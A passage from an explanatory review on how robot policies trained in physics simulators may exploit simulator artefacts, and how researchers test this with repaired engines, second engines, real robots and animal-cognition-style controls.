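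Artefacts also appeared in 19 of LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks, 16 of them in the can task, where a thrown can may fall back into the basket. When the team replayed all 59 affected episodes with a brief cap on the thrown object, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. A success rate can therefore include both failures and successes caused by artefacts. Artefacts can also affect the rate before the policy starts, because RoboTwin leaves out any scene in which its own scripted demonstration fails. In the can task, 16 of the 22 scenes it left out contained an artefact.

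The false contact mostly hurt these policies' performance, and they had not learned to seek it out. A policy trained by trial and error in the same engine could learn to avoid placing objects near the wall, which might look like sensible caution even though a real basket would hold them.

Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of scoring the five tasks, each of which requires a different assumption.

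| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Count the original outcome | Every throw is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Use the outcome of the replay with a brief cap | The same commands would still be the policy's choice without the throw | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | Leave them out | They are as hard as the other episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
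| New runs | Run the policy again with the cap on throughout | The cap affects nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes before replay. Replay adds 21 successes and removes 10, for a total of 227. Excluding the flagged episodes leaves 197 successes in 201 episodes. If the artefacts affected only the flagged episodes, the true success rate is between 75.8%, counting all of them as failures, and 98.5%, counting all of them as successes.

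The assumption behind the new runs is wrong for some tasks. With the cap on throughout, LingBot-VA's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Excluding episodes with the artefact is doubtful too, because an episode in which the robot never gets the can to the basket can't contain it. Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score, but a capped engine still pushes the can out of an overlap that doesn't exist, just more slowly. Repairing the engine is better where the cause is known, because the new score then needs no correction.

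The choice of score can also change which policy looks better. HyVLA leads in the reported scores, but LingBot-VA leads under exclusion. In the repaired engine, HyVLA succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes and LingBot-VA in 98 of 100. HyVLA then succeeded in 196 of another 200, so there may be no real difference between the two policies.

### Running the strategy in a second engine

Testing in a second engine can expose faults that nobody has thought to look for. Zhou and colleagues put the can in 300 positions around the basket wall, nearly all overlapping it, and let each engine separate the two. PhysX threw the can in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. But MuJoCo's share rose to 42% when the researchers made its contacts respond faster, so part of the difference between the engines comes from their settings.

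Agreement between engines is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share an error. Acosta and colleagues compared simulations with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. MuJoCo and another engine, Drake, reproduced the main motion of the landing well. But when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both exaggerated how far its body twisted, probably because they treat contact as acting at single points, while a real foot presses on an area and resists twisting. A strategy that relied on this twist would work in both engines and fail on the robot.

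The researchers also tuned each engine's friction and contact settings to match 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube as closely as possible.

| Engine | Average position error, as share of cube's width | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 0.22 |

The measured friction coefficient was 0.18. Each engine apparently needs a different value to compensate for its other simplifications, so using the same number in a second engine may not reproduce the same floor. Morgenstein (2026) warns in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that settings fitted for one simulator may not carry over to another.

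MuJoCo was the least accurate engine for the cube tosses, although it had been by far the most consistent in the tests by Erez and colleagues. Those tests measured how closely an engine follows its own equations, not how closely it matches real motion. The ranking also depends on the task, so no single engine is best for checking every strategy. MuJoCo matched Cassie's landings somewhat better than Drake did, but *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) cites a comparison with real data on handling objects in which PyBullet did better than MuJoCo.

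### When a sound strategy fails in another engine

A policy may fail in a second engine because its strategy depends on an artefact of the first, or because the policy has adapted too closely to harmless details of the first. A policy that fails for the latter reason is *brittle*, but another policy could still use the same strategy successfully in the second engine.

In SimuGuard, Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's recorded commands in the repaired engine, and 27 of the 197 successes without a flagged artefact became failures. The repair also slightly alters ordinary contacts while the robot grips an object, so the motion drifts and the recorded commands no longer fit. When the policy could respond to its observations, it did as well as before or better. The fixed plans in the Causal Curiosity and GalilAI experiments would be just as vulnerable to this drift.

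Policies that do respond can also be brittle. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) moved policies for taking objects from a person's hand from Bullet to Isaac Gym. One policy's success rate fell below 20%, and it often missed the object or gripped only part of it. Another policy had a higher success rate, and some of its failures came from starting to grasp at the wrong time. Grasping is physically sound, so these failures are better evidence of weaknesses in the policies than of a flaw in the strategy.

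A good policy can fail even in a more accurate simulator. Singh trained a simulator on MuJoCo data and ran the original team's walking policy for ANYmal in it. The robot fell in 15.5% of episodes. With the same policy, it walked in the team's own learned simulator, even though that simulator predicted MuJoCo's motion less accurately.

Varying the physics during training makes policies less brittle. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained policies in Isaac Gym to drag buried obstacles out of soil. The policies succeeded in over 90% of trials in a second simulator and on a real excavator, compared with under 20% for policies trained without the main variations. Someone who tested only the less successful policies might have wrongly concluded that the strategy was an exploit. *PolySim* (2025) goes further by training a humanoid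 in three simulators at once before testing it in MuJoCo. Two of the three, IsaacGym and IsaacSim, are built on PhysX, so a strategy could still exploit a fault they share.

### Retraining in the altered simulator

Retraining can show whether a strategy depends on an artefact or is just brittle. The researcher removes the suspected artefact, trains new policies with the same reward, and checks whether the strategy reappears.

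| Old policy in the altered simulator | New policies trained there | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still succeeds | Not needed | The strategy doesn't depend on what changed. |
| Fails | Find the strategy and score about as well | The old policy was brittle. |
| Fails | Don't find it, although new runs in the original simulator do | The strategy depends on what changed. |

To test box surfing, a researcher could let agents push themselves only when standing on the floor. If newly trained seekers still learned to bring ramps to the fort but never surfed, that would support the view that climbing ramps is physically sound, while surfing depends on the unrealistic force.

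The comparison with new runs in the original simulator is essential, because a strategy that appears in one run out of ten may be missing from the altered simulator by chance. In *PhySA*, the method reduced a simulated humanoid's joint acceleration by 59.5% in one MuJoCo run, but by an average of only 7.2% in three repeat runs, which could also be chance. In a second simulator, Isaac, the average reduction was 2.2%. Without the repeat runs, the gap between 59.5% and 2.2% might have suggested that the improvement depended on MuJoCo, when there was no reliable improvement in MuJoCo to begin with.

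*UniLab* (2026) trains one policy in each of two engines and runs both policies in both engines, a design that would help test for an artefact. If each policy learns the strategy but works only in its own engine, both are probably brittle. If the strategy emerges in only one engine, it is more likely to depend on an artefact. UniLab tests a single trained policy per engine and task, so several training runs would be needed to distinguish either result from chance. It also adjusts the reward to each engine, which could change what a policy learns.

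If a strategy fails in an altered simulator, that shows only that it needed something the researcher removed. Removing friction would stop any robot from walking, but that wouldn't make walking an exploit. To show that a strategy is an exploit, the altered simulator has to be more realistic than the original in the respect that matters, and establishing that requires a known error or a measurement. Replacing the whole physics engine changes many things at once, so it is better to change one suspected cause at a time where possible.

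For the hip-sliding humanoid, the researcher could leave the fall rule off and retrain in Brax with a shorter time step, then with a more accurate friction rule. If the humanoid still slid just as fast with its feet in the air, errors from the time step and friction rule would no longer be a good explanation. If it still lay down but had to drag itself slowly, the posture would be sound and only the gliding would be an artefact.

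## What does success on a real robot show?

Even a repaired simulator may contain unnoticed errors. A real robot has no contact solver or time step, so a strategy that works on it can't depend on faults in either. But a strategy can also fail on a real robot for reasons unrelated to simulator artefacts. The *reality gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real robot.

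### Mapping the gap for one small robot

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured this difference for a four-legged robot built from a kit. Its eight motors swing back and forth once a second. Two numbers determine the gait, one setting the angle around which the motors swing and the other how far they swing. The score is the distance the robot covers in 10 seconds.

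The team first searched in the Bullet engine for the best two numbers, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. Over ten searches, the winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the robot. The distances on the robot varied widely between searches, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres.

Only two numbers defined each gait, so the researchers could map nearly every possible one. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot (over 15 hours of walking) and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four separate peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits did very well in simulation and very badly in reality. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, so the simulator's reliability depended on the gait.

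Mouret and colleagues attribute the gap between simulation and the real robot mainly to the feet slipping, which the physics engine computes poorly, and to off-balance gaits, in which small errors grow quickly. An off-balance gait may rely on sound physics and still turn out differently on the real robot, so a large gap is a reason to suspect an exploit but doesn't prove one.

### Hiding unreliable effects in noise

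In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, who worked on evolving robot controllers, proposed a way to stop a search from using effects that the simulator gets wrong. The engineer varies those effects at random, so that a strategy relying on them works only some of the time. The search then favours strategies that rely on the parts of the simulation that stay fixed. Jakobi called this hiding the effects in an "envelope of noise".

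How well this works depends on the kind of noise. In an invented example, a simulated arm can either push a box 40 centimetres or jab it so that a faulty contact solver throws it 100 centimetres.

| How the simulator varies the throw | Average distance for the jab | Strategy that scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| It always occurs at full strength | 100 cm | Jab |
| Its distance varies evenly from 50 to 150 cm | 100 cm | Jab |
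| It occurs in half of the episodes | 50 cm | Jab |
| It occurs in 30% of the episodes | 30 cm | Push |

Noise that only varies the strength of the throw doesn't change its average value. To make the jab unattractive, the engineer has to remove the throw from most episodes, which requires knowing that the throw exists. Mouret and colleagues make a similar objection. Jakobi had some success with a six-legged robot, but he gave no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much.

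The modern successor of this idea is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws new physical parameters for every episode. The training algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest value of

average over ξ of V(π, M_ξ)

where ξ is a set of parameters such as masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths, M_ξ is the simulator with those parameters, and V is the expected total reward of policy π. The engineer chooses ranges wide enough that the real robot probably falls somewhere inside them.

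A policy can do well on this average by using a movement that works tolerably across the whole range, such as a firm grip that holds both slippery and rough objects. It can also estimate the current parameters from how the object responds and adjust its commands. Only the adjusting policy tracks a causal factor, but both may succeed on a real robot.

A 2020 review, *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, treats the reality gap as another large disturbance. On this view, a design that behaves the same way under large disturbances in simulation will probably also work in reality. This is reasonable if the disturbances resemble the simulator's actual errors. In the hide-and-seek game, for example, varying the weight of the boxes would not have corrected the force that let seekers surf, because the simulator applied no opposite force at any weight.

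*On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning* (Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained to keep a simulated iCub humanoid upright when pushed. The team randomised some properties of the simulation during training. The simulated robot learned to use its ankles and hips, take steps, and throw its upper body around to regain balance. Engineers already use ankle, hip and stepping strategies in hand-designed controllers, so the basic mechanics are credible. But the team tested the policy only in simulation, and warns that learned motions often exploit glitches. A trial on the real iCub would show whether these movements depend on such glitches.

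### Choosing gaits that the simulator predicts well

Mouret and colleagues' *transferability approach* learns where the simulator is inaccurate and steers the search away from those areas, rather than hiding the errors. It scores each gait on the distance covered in simulation and on an estimate of how closely the real robot would reproduce the simulated motion. The second score penalizes gaits that exploit the simulator's errors. The distance score is still needed because a robot that stands still is easy to predict and would do well on the second score alone.

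The method works as follows:

1. The algorithm keeps a population of 40 gaits and improves it over 200 generations, trying to raise both scores.
2. Every 20 generations, the team runs one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the others.
3. A motion-capture system records the robot's path, and the program measures how far it departs from the simulated path.
4. From these few comparisons, the program estimates the mismatch for untested gaits. It assumes that gaits with a similar distance, average body height and final heading in simulation will have a similar mismatch.
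5. At the end, the team takes the gait with the best simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

This method needs only about ten trials on the robot, and it can reject artefacts that nobody has diagnosed. For example, many simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. The program can learn to treat any gait in which the body rises above a certain height as unreliable, even if nobody has identified which part of the contact solver is at fault.

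The drawback is that the method misses some of the fastest gaits. The best possible distance was about 1,500 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot, and the method found neither optimum. The gaits it found fell short of the simulated optimum, but they went nearly as far on the robot as in simulation. They also did better on the robot than the best gaits from any other method the team tried, including a 20-trial search directly on the robot and simulation followed by ten steps of fine-tuning on the robot.

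Such a search may avoid some physically sound gaits. A real robot could use a fast, off-balance gait that Bullet can't predict, and the method would penalize it along with the exploits. The experiment was also easy, with two numbers to choose and many good gaits available, although the team reports similar results in a second, maze task.

### How a robot hand learned to grasp

The best-known emergent behaviours to carry over from simulation to a real robot come from OpenAI's work with a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy in the MuJoCo simulator to turn a block in the hand to a requested orientation. The simulation randomised sizes, masses, friction and motor strength, among other things. The policy then controlled a real hand without having trained on one.

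Over ten trials, the real hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time. In simulation the median was 50, the most the team counted. A policy trained without randomisation reached a median of 0 on the real hand. This is strong evidence that randomisation helped the policy transfer, although it still performed considerably worse on the real hand than in simulation.

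OpenAI had not rewarded any particular way of holding the block, but it recognised several of the hand's grasps from a standard classification of human grasps. These included pinches between two fingertips and grips with three or four fingers. The hand also pivoted the block between two fingers, moved its fingers one at a time to new positions, and used gravity to help turn the block. It tended to pinch with the thumb and little finger, where a person would use the thumb and index finger. OpenAI noted that this hand's little finger has an extra joint, which makes it more agile than the others.

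These movements all occurred on real hardware, so none depends on a simulator artefact. But the team identified them by watching, and didn't block a grasp or a finger movement to see how performance changed. The comparison without randomisation altered the whole policy, so it can't show how much any one grasp contributed.

A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI used the same kind of hand to turn the faces of a cube. A conventional program chose the turns, and the policy had to carry them out. The training program automatically widened the ranges of its random parameters as the policy improved. The best policy finished the hardest scrambles in 20% of trials. It also kept working for a while when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two fingers together. Success under these changes is more informative than success under normal conditions, but these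 demonstrations had no measured success rates.

### Angling and swinging a cable

*SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one emergent movement more directly. A robot arm holds one end of a cable and has to press the cable into a U-shaped clip, as a worker does when fitting wiring in a car. The simulated cable is a chain of 18 short rigid pieces connected by springy joints. The team calls this an approximation and says it doesn't correspond to the usual properties of a material. The reward depends on how close the cable gets to the middle of the clip, with bonuses for holding the cable and for success.

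The policy worked with real cables even though the simulated cable is crude. It threaded a nylon rope through one clip in all 24 trials, through two clips in 22 of 24, and through three in 18 of 24. In a separate test with a single clip, Tao and colleagues compared policies trained with different amounts of variation in the cable's starting position. Policies trained without this variation succeeded in 5 of 20 real trials, and those trained with the most variation succeeded in 15 of 20.

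The researchers noticed two emergent movements. In one, which they call *angling*, the gripper tilts upward as it moves, which pushes the cable down into the clip. To test the effect of the tilt, they scripted a movement that followed the same path but held the gripper at a fixed angle. Only the policy seated the cable, pushing it about 8 millimetres (roughly the cable's thickness) further down than the script did.

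This comparison changes only the tilt, so it supports the claim that tilting helps, but Tao and colleagues present only one such comparison. A cable never lies exactly the same way twice, and a script can't correct for small differences as the policy can. Twenty runs of each version from matched starting positions would show how often the tilt changes the result.

The other movement is *swinging*. When the cable curves to the right of the clip, the gripper swings left around the clip, and when the cable curves left, it swings right. The team saw this on the real robot but never tested the policy with only the swing removed. The closest test varied how much of the cable the policy could sense. With the position of one point on the cable, the policy made nearly the same movement every time and succeeded in 1 of 20 trials. With two points, which reveal the cable's direction, it angled and swung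 and succeeded in 11. With four points, it succeeded in 15. Sensing the cable's shape clearly matters, but a policy that can't sense it loses every response to the curve, not just the swing, so the test doesn't show how much the swing itself contributes.

### What transfer rules out

If a strategy succeeds on a robot that lacks a certain simulator artefact, the strategy doesn't need that artefact, but people often infer more than this result supports.

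Success on a real robot is evidence about a simulated strategy only if the robot used the same strategy in reality. A policy that reacts to its surroundings may have several. Suppose an arm can either push a box 40 centimetres or jab it, and a simulator error makes the jab throw the box 100 centimetres in 30% of episodes. A policy that jabs first, then pushes if the box hasn't flown away, averages 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 centimetres in simulation. That beats pushing alone, so training would favour it. On a real table, this policy would jab the box to no effect and then push it successfully. The success rate alone would not reveal the exploit, but comparing the whole recorded motion with the simulated one, as Mouret and colleagues did with their robot's path, would help.

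A simulator artefact can also improve a strategy that works without it. A gait that covers 1,300 millimetres in simulation and 400 on the robot doesn't need an artefact to move, but the other 900 millimetres may well depend on one. A claim that a strategy has transferred should therefore include its scores both in simulation and on the robot.

Transfer to a real robot doesn't show that the policy represents the cause of its success. The four-legged robot's controller is a formula with two fixed numbers. It receives no information about the floor or the robot's body, so it can't detect friction or weight or respond to them. Some of its gaits still worked well on the real robot because the search had kept numbers that suited that robot on that floor.

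Either explanation is possible for a neural network that receives sensor readings. OpenAI's hand may have adapted to the real block, or it may have learned movements that tolerate many different blocks. OpenAI later looked for evidence in the policy's memory with probes, small models trained to read quantities from a network's internal activity. The soaring gliders instead used a readable table that listed the response to each cue. The cable policy's swing changes direction with the curve of the cable, which is good evidence of tracking. That evidence comes from the varied conditions rather than from the success rate.

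### Why a failure proves less

A strategy that fails on the real robot may have depended on a simulator artefact, but the sensors, delays or motors could also be responsible. If a block slides at half a metre a second and the camera image arrives 50 milliseconds late, the block is 2.5 centimetres from its position in the image. A finger that would have caught it in simulation misses, even if the simulated contact was perfect. For this reason, Ferigo and colleagues left noisy sensors and quantities that the real iCub can't estimate accurately out of the inputs to their humanoid's policy.

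Tao and colleagues ran into a problem with motors. They first tuned the simulated arm, as is usual, to respond to commands like the real one, but the joints still differed by half a degree on average. In a joint 60 centimetres from the gripper, that error shifts the gripper by about 5 millimetres, and the cable is only 8 millimetres thick. Policies trained with the tuned arm succeeded in 0 of 20 trials, and in 10 of 20 when the reward also penalised touching the table or the clip.

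The method that succeeded in 15 of 20 keeps the simulator running while the real robot works. At each step, the program copies the real arm's joint angles into the simulator and gives the policy the measured shape of the real cable. It then applies the policy's command to the simulated arm and tells the real arm to move to the position the simulated arm reached. The real arm therefore follows the simulated motion even if its motors would have responded differently to the original command.

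The later success makes it unlikely that the policy was exploiting the crude simulated cable, as the 0 out of 20 alone might have suggested, because the cable model was still crude. The earlier failures were partly due to the arm's safety system, which stops the arm after a hard collision with the clip. The comparison is imperfect because Tao and colleagues trained separate policies for the two methods.

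Success on a real robot is also harder to interpret when the simulator runs during real use. In one demonstration, the team removed the clip from the running simulation but left the real clip in place, and the same policy drove the gripper into the real clip. When the team put the clip back in the simulation, the simulated collision stopped the arm in time. The success therefore depended on both the policy and the simulator. It does show that the cable handling works in reality, because the cable was real and the simulator no longer contained one.

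To find out why a strategy failed, researchers can replay the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and look for when the two motions first differ. If the joint motions differ before the robot touches anything, the motor model is a likely cause. If the joint motions match but the object moves differently on contact, the contact solver is a more likely cause. Researchers can also add the measured delays and motor errors to the simulator. If the strategy then fails there too, those delays and errors could explain the failure without an exploit.

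### Circuits that depended on their laboratory

A strategy that works in one real laboratory may not work anywhere else, because it can depend on that laboratory's quirks. The electronic circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers are an extreme example. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) explain that the score rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise, because otherwise evolution could hardly get started. This let the radio circuits score well. Many were so sensitive that their output rose when a person's hand came near.

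Other circuits did produce the steady rhythm the researchers wanted. In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced one within 1% of the target frequency. But replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. When the researchers simulated the circuits, including all the stray electrical effects they expected, the simulated versions didn't oscillate at all. The simulator lacked something the circuits depended on, so testing in simulation would have ruled out circuits that worked.

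In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them. They had depended on the oscilloscope's electrical connection to ground. The circuits worked in a simulation with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, which confirmed the explanation. The same reasoning applies when testing whether a simulated robot's behaviour depends on a simulator artefact.

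A second case shows why restoring the conditions matters. Some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but after the researchers loaded them again, they ran whether the iron was on or off, so they didn't need it. Unplugging the iron had apparently disturbed the power supply, and the circuits couldn't recover on their own. They seemed to depend on an electrical charge left behind at the start, because they also failed when the researchers set their switches in a different order.

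These circuits evolved on real hardware, so evolution could favor circuits that used such quirks. A policy trained only in simulation can't have learned the quirks of a particular laboratory, although it may still benefit from one, such as an unusually sticky floor. The risk grows when researchers use real trials to help choose a strategy. The transferability approach selects gaits partly by how they perform on one robot and one floor, so a worn joint or a slight slope could affect the choice.

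Repeating the trials on another copy of the robot, in another room or with other objects would expose many of these dependencies. Tao and colleagues tried other objects. Their policy succeeded in 18 of 24 three-clip trials with a network cable and a charging cable, just as with the nylon rope, and in 14 of 24 with a thicker HDMI cable. This makes it unlikely that the policy depended on a peculiarity of the rope, but the trials with all four cables used the same clips, bench and arm.

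## What behaviour would show an understanding of physics?

A strategy can succeed on a real robot, in a new room and with new objects, even if the policy doesn't track the cause of its success. Researchers who study animals have faced the same problem for decades. A monkey that uses a stick to get food out of a tube may know very little about why the stick works.

### The trap-tube experiments

Visalberghi and Trinca (1989), in *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys*, put food inside a clear horizontal tube and gave four capuchin monkeys sticks to push it out. Three did so without teaching. When the monkeys had to combine or alter the sticks before using them, they always got the food but kept making errors however often they tried. Visalberghi and Trinca therefore distinguished between performing a task and understanding it.

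In the *trap-tube* task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a tube that has a hole in the middle and a small trap below the hole. The food lies on one side of the hole. A stick inserted at one end pushes the food out, but a stick inserted at the other end pushes it into the trap, and the animal loses it. Visalberghi and Limongelli gave four capuchins 140 attempts each in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994). Three did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved until it succeeded in 95% of its last 60 attempts.

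Further tests showed that Rb, a monkey who on video would seem to understand traps, was following a rule about distance. When the trap is in the middle, the correct end for the stick is always the one further from the food, so a monkey that learns this can ignore the trap.

In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five chimpanzees on a tool-using task with a trap, and two did far better than chance. The researchers then moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle, so the chimpanzees could no longer choose the correct end by distance. The results ruled out that strategy, and the researchers concluded that the two chimpanzees probably understood how their action caused the outcome.

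The chimpanzees could still have succeeded by following a simple rule, such as always pushing the food away from the trap, as the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out. To check for this, researchers turn the tube over so that the trap is above the food and can't catch it. The food can then be pushed out of either end. Chimpanzees in a later study still tended to push it away from the trap.

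The inverted tube is a weaker control than it seems. Avoiding a harmless trap does the animal no harm, so even one that understands traps perfectly has no reason to change its habit. Adult humans also fail critical controls in the trap-tube task, according to *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*. Failing those controls therefore can't show that chimpanzees lack an understanding that people have.

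In 2006, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, replaced this control with a tube that has two traps, only one of which catches the food. The food either slid across a cover on the harmless trap or fell through its open bottom to the bird. Seven of eight rooks learned to choose the harmless side, and all seven still succeeded when the researchers swapped one kind of harmless trap for the other. But the trap that caught the food looked the same in both tubes, so the rooks could have succeeded by avoiding anything that looked like it.

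The last two tubes removed this cue by combining the two traps that had been harmless. One tube had stoppers at both ends, so the food could come out only through the bottomless trap. The other lay close to the ground, so food that fell through the bottomless trap was out of reach, and the bird had to move it across the covered one. Six of the seven rooks failed these tests and one passed both. The University of Cambridge's *And you thought bird brains was an insult* presents the study as a sign that rooks can apply "more sophisticated cognition" to physical tasks. One bird may have done so, but the other six had probably learned what the working trap looked like.

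### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did, a rule now known as *Morgan's canon*. For Rb, the canon favours the distance rule over an understanding of traps.

The main objection to the canon is that it favours the simpler explanation before there is any evidence for it. In Rb's case, the extra tests provided the evidence, and the canon added nothing. The "lower" explanation isn't always the simpler one either. Explaining the successful rook's behaviour by learned associations might take a separate rule for each of the four tubes, while an understanding that food falls through gaps and can't pass through stoppers would cover them all. It is fairer to treat both explanations as hypotheses, look for conditions in which they predict different behaviour, and leave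 the question open until such a test exists.

Researchers often have better evidence about robots than a preference for simpler explanations, because they know what happened in training. A walking policy probably doesn't track friction if friction never varied in training, but it may if friction varied widely and its sensors could detect its feet slipping.

Training can also hide knowledge. In *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, New Caledonian crows had to drop objects into a tube of water to raise floating food. Before one test, the crows had been rewarded 30 times for choosing floating objects, which are useless for this task. They chose badly at first but learned to pick sinking objects within 30 trials. One explanation is that the old habit masked some understanding of the task. A robot's policy may fail a test for a similar reason.

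### Setting a cue against a cause

The animal experiments suggest a test for robots. The researcher changes a surface cue while keeping the physics the same, then changes the physics while keeping the cue the same, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes with the cue or with the physics.

Suppose a simulated arm has learned to push boxes across a table with a friction coefficient of 0.5. In training, every red box weighed 1 kilogram and every blue box 2 kilograms. The arm pushes red boxes with 6 newtons and blue boxes with 12, which moves either box about 14 centimetres in half a second. These results can't show whether the arm responds to colour, mass or the resistance it feels, but the following tests can.

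| Test | Arm follows colour | Arm tracks mass | Arm tracks resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 kg box is painted blue | 12 N, box moves 89 cm | 6 N, box moves 14 cm | 6 N, box moves 14 cm |
| A red box holds extra weight, 2 kg in total | 6 N, box stays put | 12 N, box moves 14 cm | 12 N, box moves 14 cm |
| A red 1 kg box stands on a rougher table, friction coefficient 1 | 6 N, box stays put | 6 N, box stays put | 11 N, box moves 14 cm |

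Painting the box changes only its colour. If the arm still pushes correctly, it wasn't relying on colour, but it may have relied on another visible difference, such as size. Adding hidden weight tests all the visible cues at once because the box looks the same.

The test on the rougher table shows which cause the arm responds to. An arm that weighs each box by lifting it briefly would pass both tests of mass but fail this one, because it ignores friction. When a test rules out one simple rule, another can still explain the behaviour, as it did with the chimpanzees.

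The test has to meet a few conditions to be fair:

- **Following the cue has to cost something.** A robot that avoids a harmless obstacle may just have no reason to stop.
- **The policy needs a way to sense the cause.** Nobody can see the hidden weight, so the arm's first touch may reasonably follow the colour. What matters is whether it adjusts its push after feeling the resistance.
- **The test objects should look familiar.** A green box might confuse the policy's vision, and it could fail for that reason alone. In *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, a study of pet dogs, the researchers fitted the tube with a working trap on one side and a harmless trap that looked equivalent on the other.
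- **The policy must not train on the test.** Otherwise it can learn a new cue, as Rb did over its 140 attempts.

An arm that passes all these tests in a simulator may still be relying on a simulator artefact, so the researcher has to check separately whether the effect occurs in the real world.

### New goals for the hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues designed five tasks to test whether the skills of agents that had learned to build forts and surf on boxes in hide-and-seek helped with new goals. The tasks used the same kinds of objects and the same actions as the game.

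For four tasks, the researchers reset the last layer of the trained network and then trained the network further. For object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small added part that reads its memory. They compared the results with those of a network that had no earlier training and one that had learned to explore by seeking out situations it had rarely seen.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Effect of training on hide-and-seek |
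|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Better than both |
| Sequential lock | Find the hidden order in which four boxes can be locked | Better than both |
| Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Better than both |
| Shelter | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as no earlier training, but slower learning |

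Earlier training on hide-and-seek therefore helped with three of the five tasks, and only slightly. The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had practised building shelters over many millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for the agents to reuse them in further training. Where hide-and-seek did help, they think the agents reused what they had learned about recognising objects and situations.

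The team repeated the tests with agents from each stage of the game. Agents from the last stage did 20% better on lock and return than agents from the first, which suggests that their memory had improved. But on the two building tasks, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as later ones. Learning to use boxes and ramps in the game apparently did little to help the agents use boxes for anything else.

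This counts against a general understanding of boxes, although resetting the last layer may have destroyed part of a skill the agents had. The tasks also change the goal but not the physics, so an agent that reused box surfing to finish one of them faster would have scored well by transferring an exploit.

### Exploring without a task

*OPEn* (Gan, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) lets an agent explore before it has any task. The agent is a ball on a walled table, simulated in PhysX, that can roll in eight directions and bump into cubes, other balls and a ramp. It explores for up to 2 million steps without outside reward, then trains for 1 million steps on each of four tests inspired by Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which researchers recreate animal psychology experiments.

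The agent then has to solve 100 new puzzles per test. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for faster solutions. The table compares an agent without the exploration phase, the agent with the best exploration method, and two of the researchers, who solved the same puzzles.

| Test | No exploration | Best exploration | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a ball | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.584 |
| Choose the more valuable ball | 0.351 | 0.386 | 0.588 |
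| Hit a ball and avoid a danger zone | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.453 |
| Use a ramp to escape from a pen | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.363 |

Exploration had no clear effect on tool use in Gan and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it helped on all four tests. Over the three training runs per method, only the gain on the simplest test, hitting a ball, is larger than the reported variation in the scores both with and without exploration. On the ramp test, the gain is 0.012, while the score without exploration varies by 0.08. The best agent scored about a third as much as the researchers did.

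Heavy cubes in the simulation are blue and light ones are purple, so an agent that sees only images can learn to choose which cubes to push by colour alone. Swapping the colours would test whether the agent had learned about weight, but Gan and colleagues did not do this in any of their four tests.

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from a 2019 competition. The agents matched the children on basic navigation but did much worse when they had to take a detour or remember where an object had gone out of sight. Both groups did badly on tool use. Children of that age use simple tools every day, so their low scores probably reflect the difficulty of these particular tests, which makes the agents' low scores hard to interpret too.

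### A robot that used a spoon to reach a bottle

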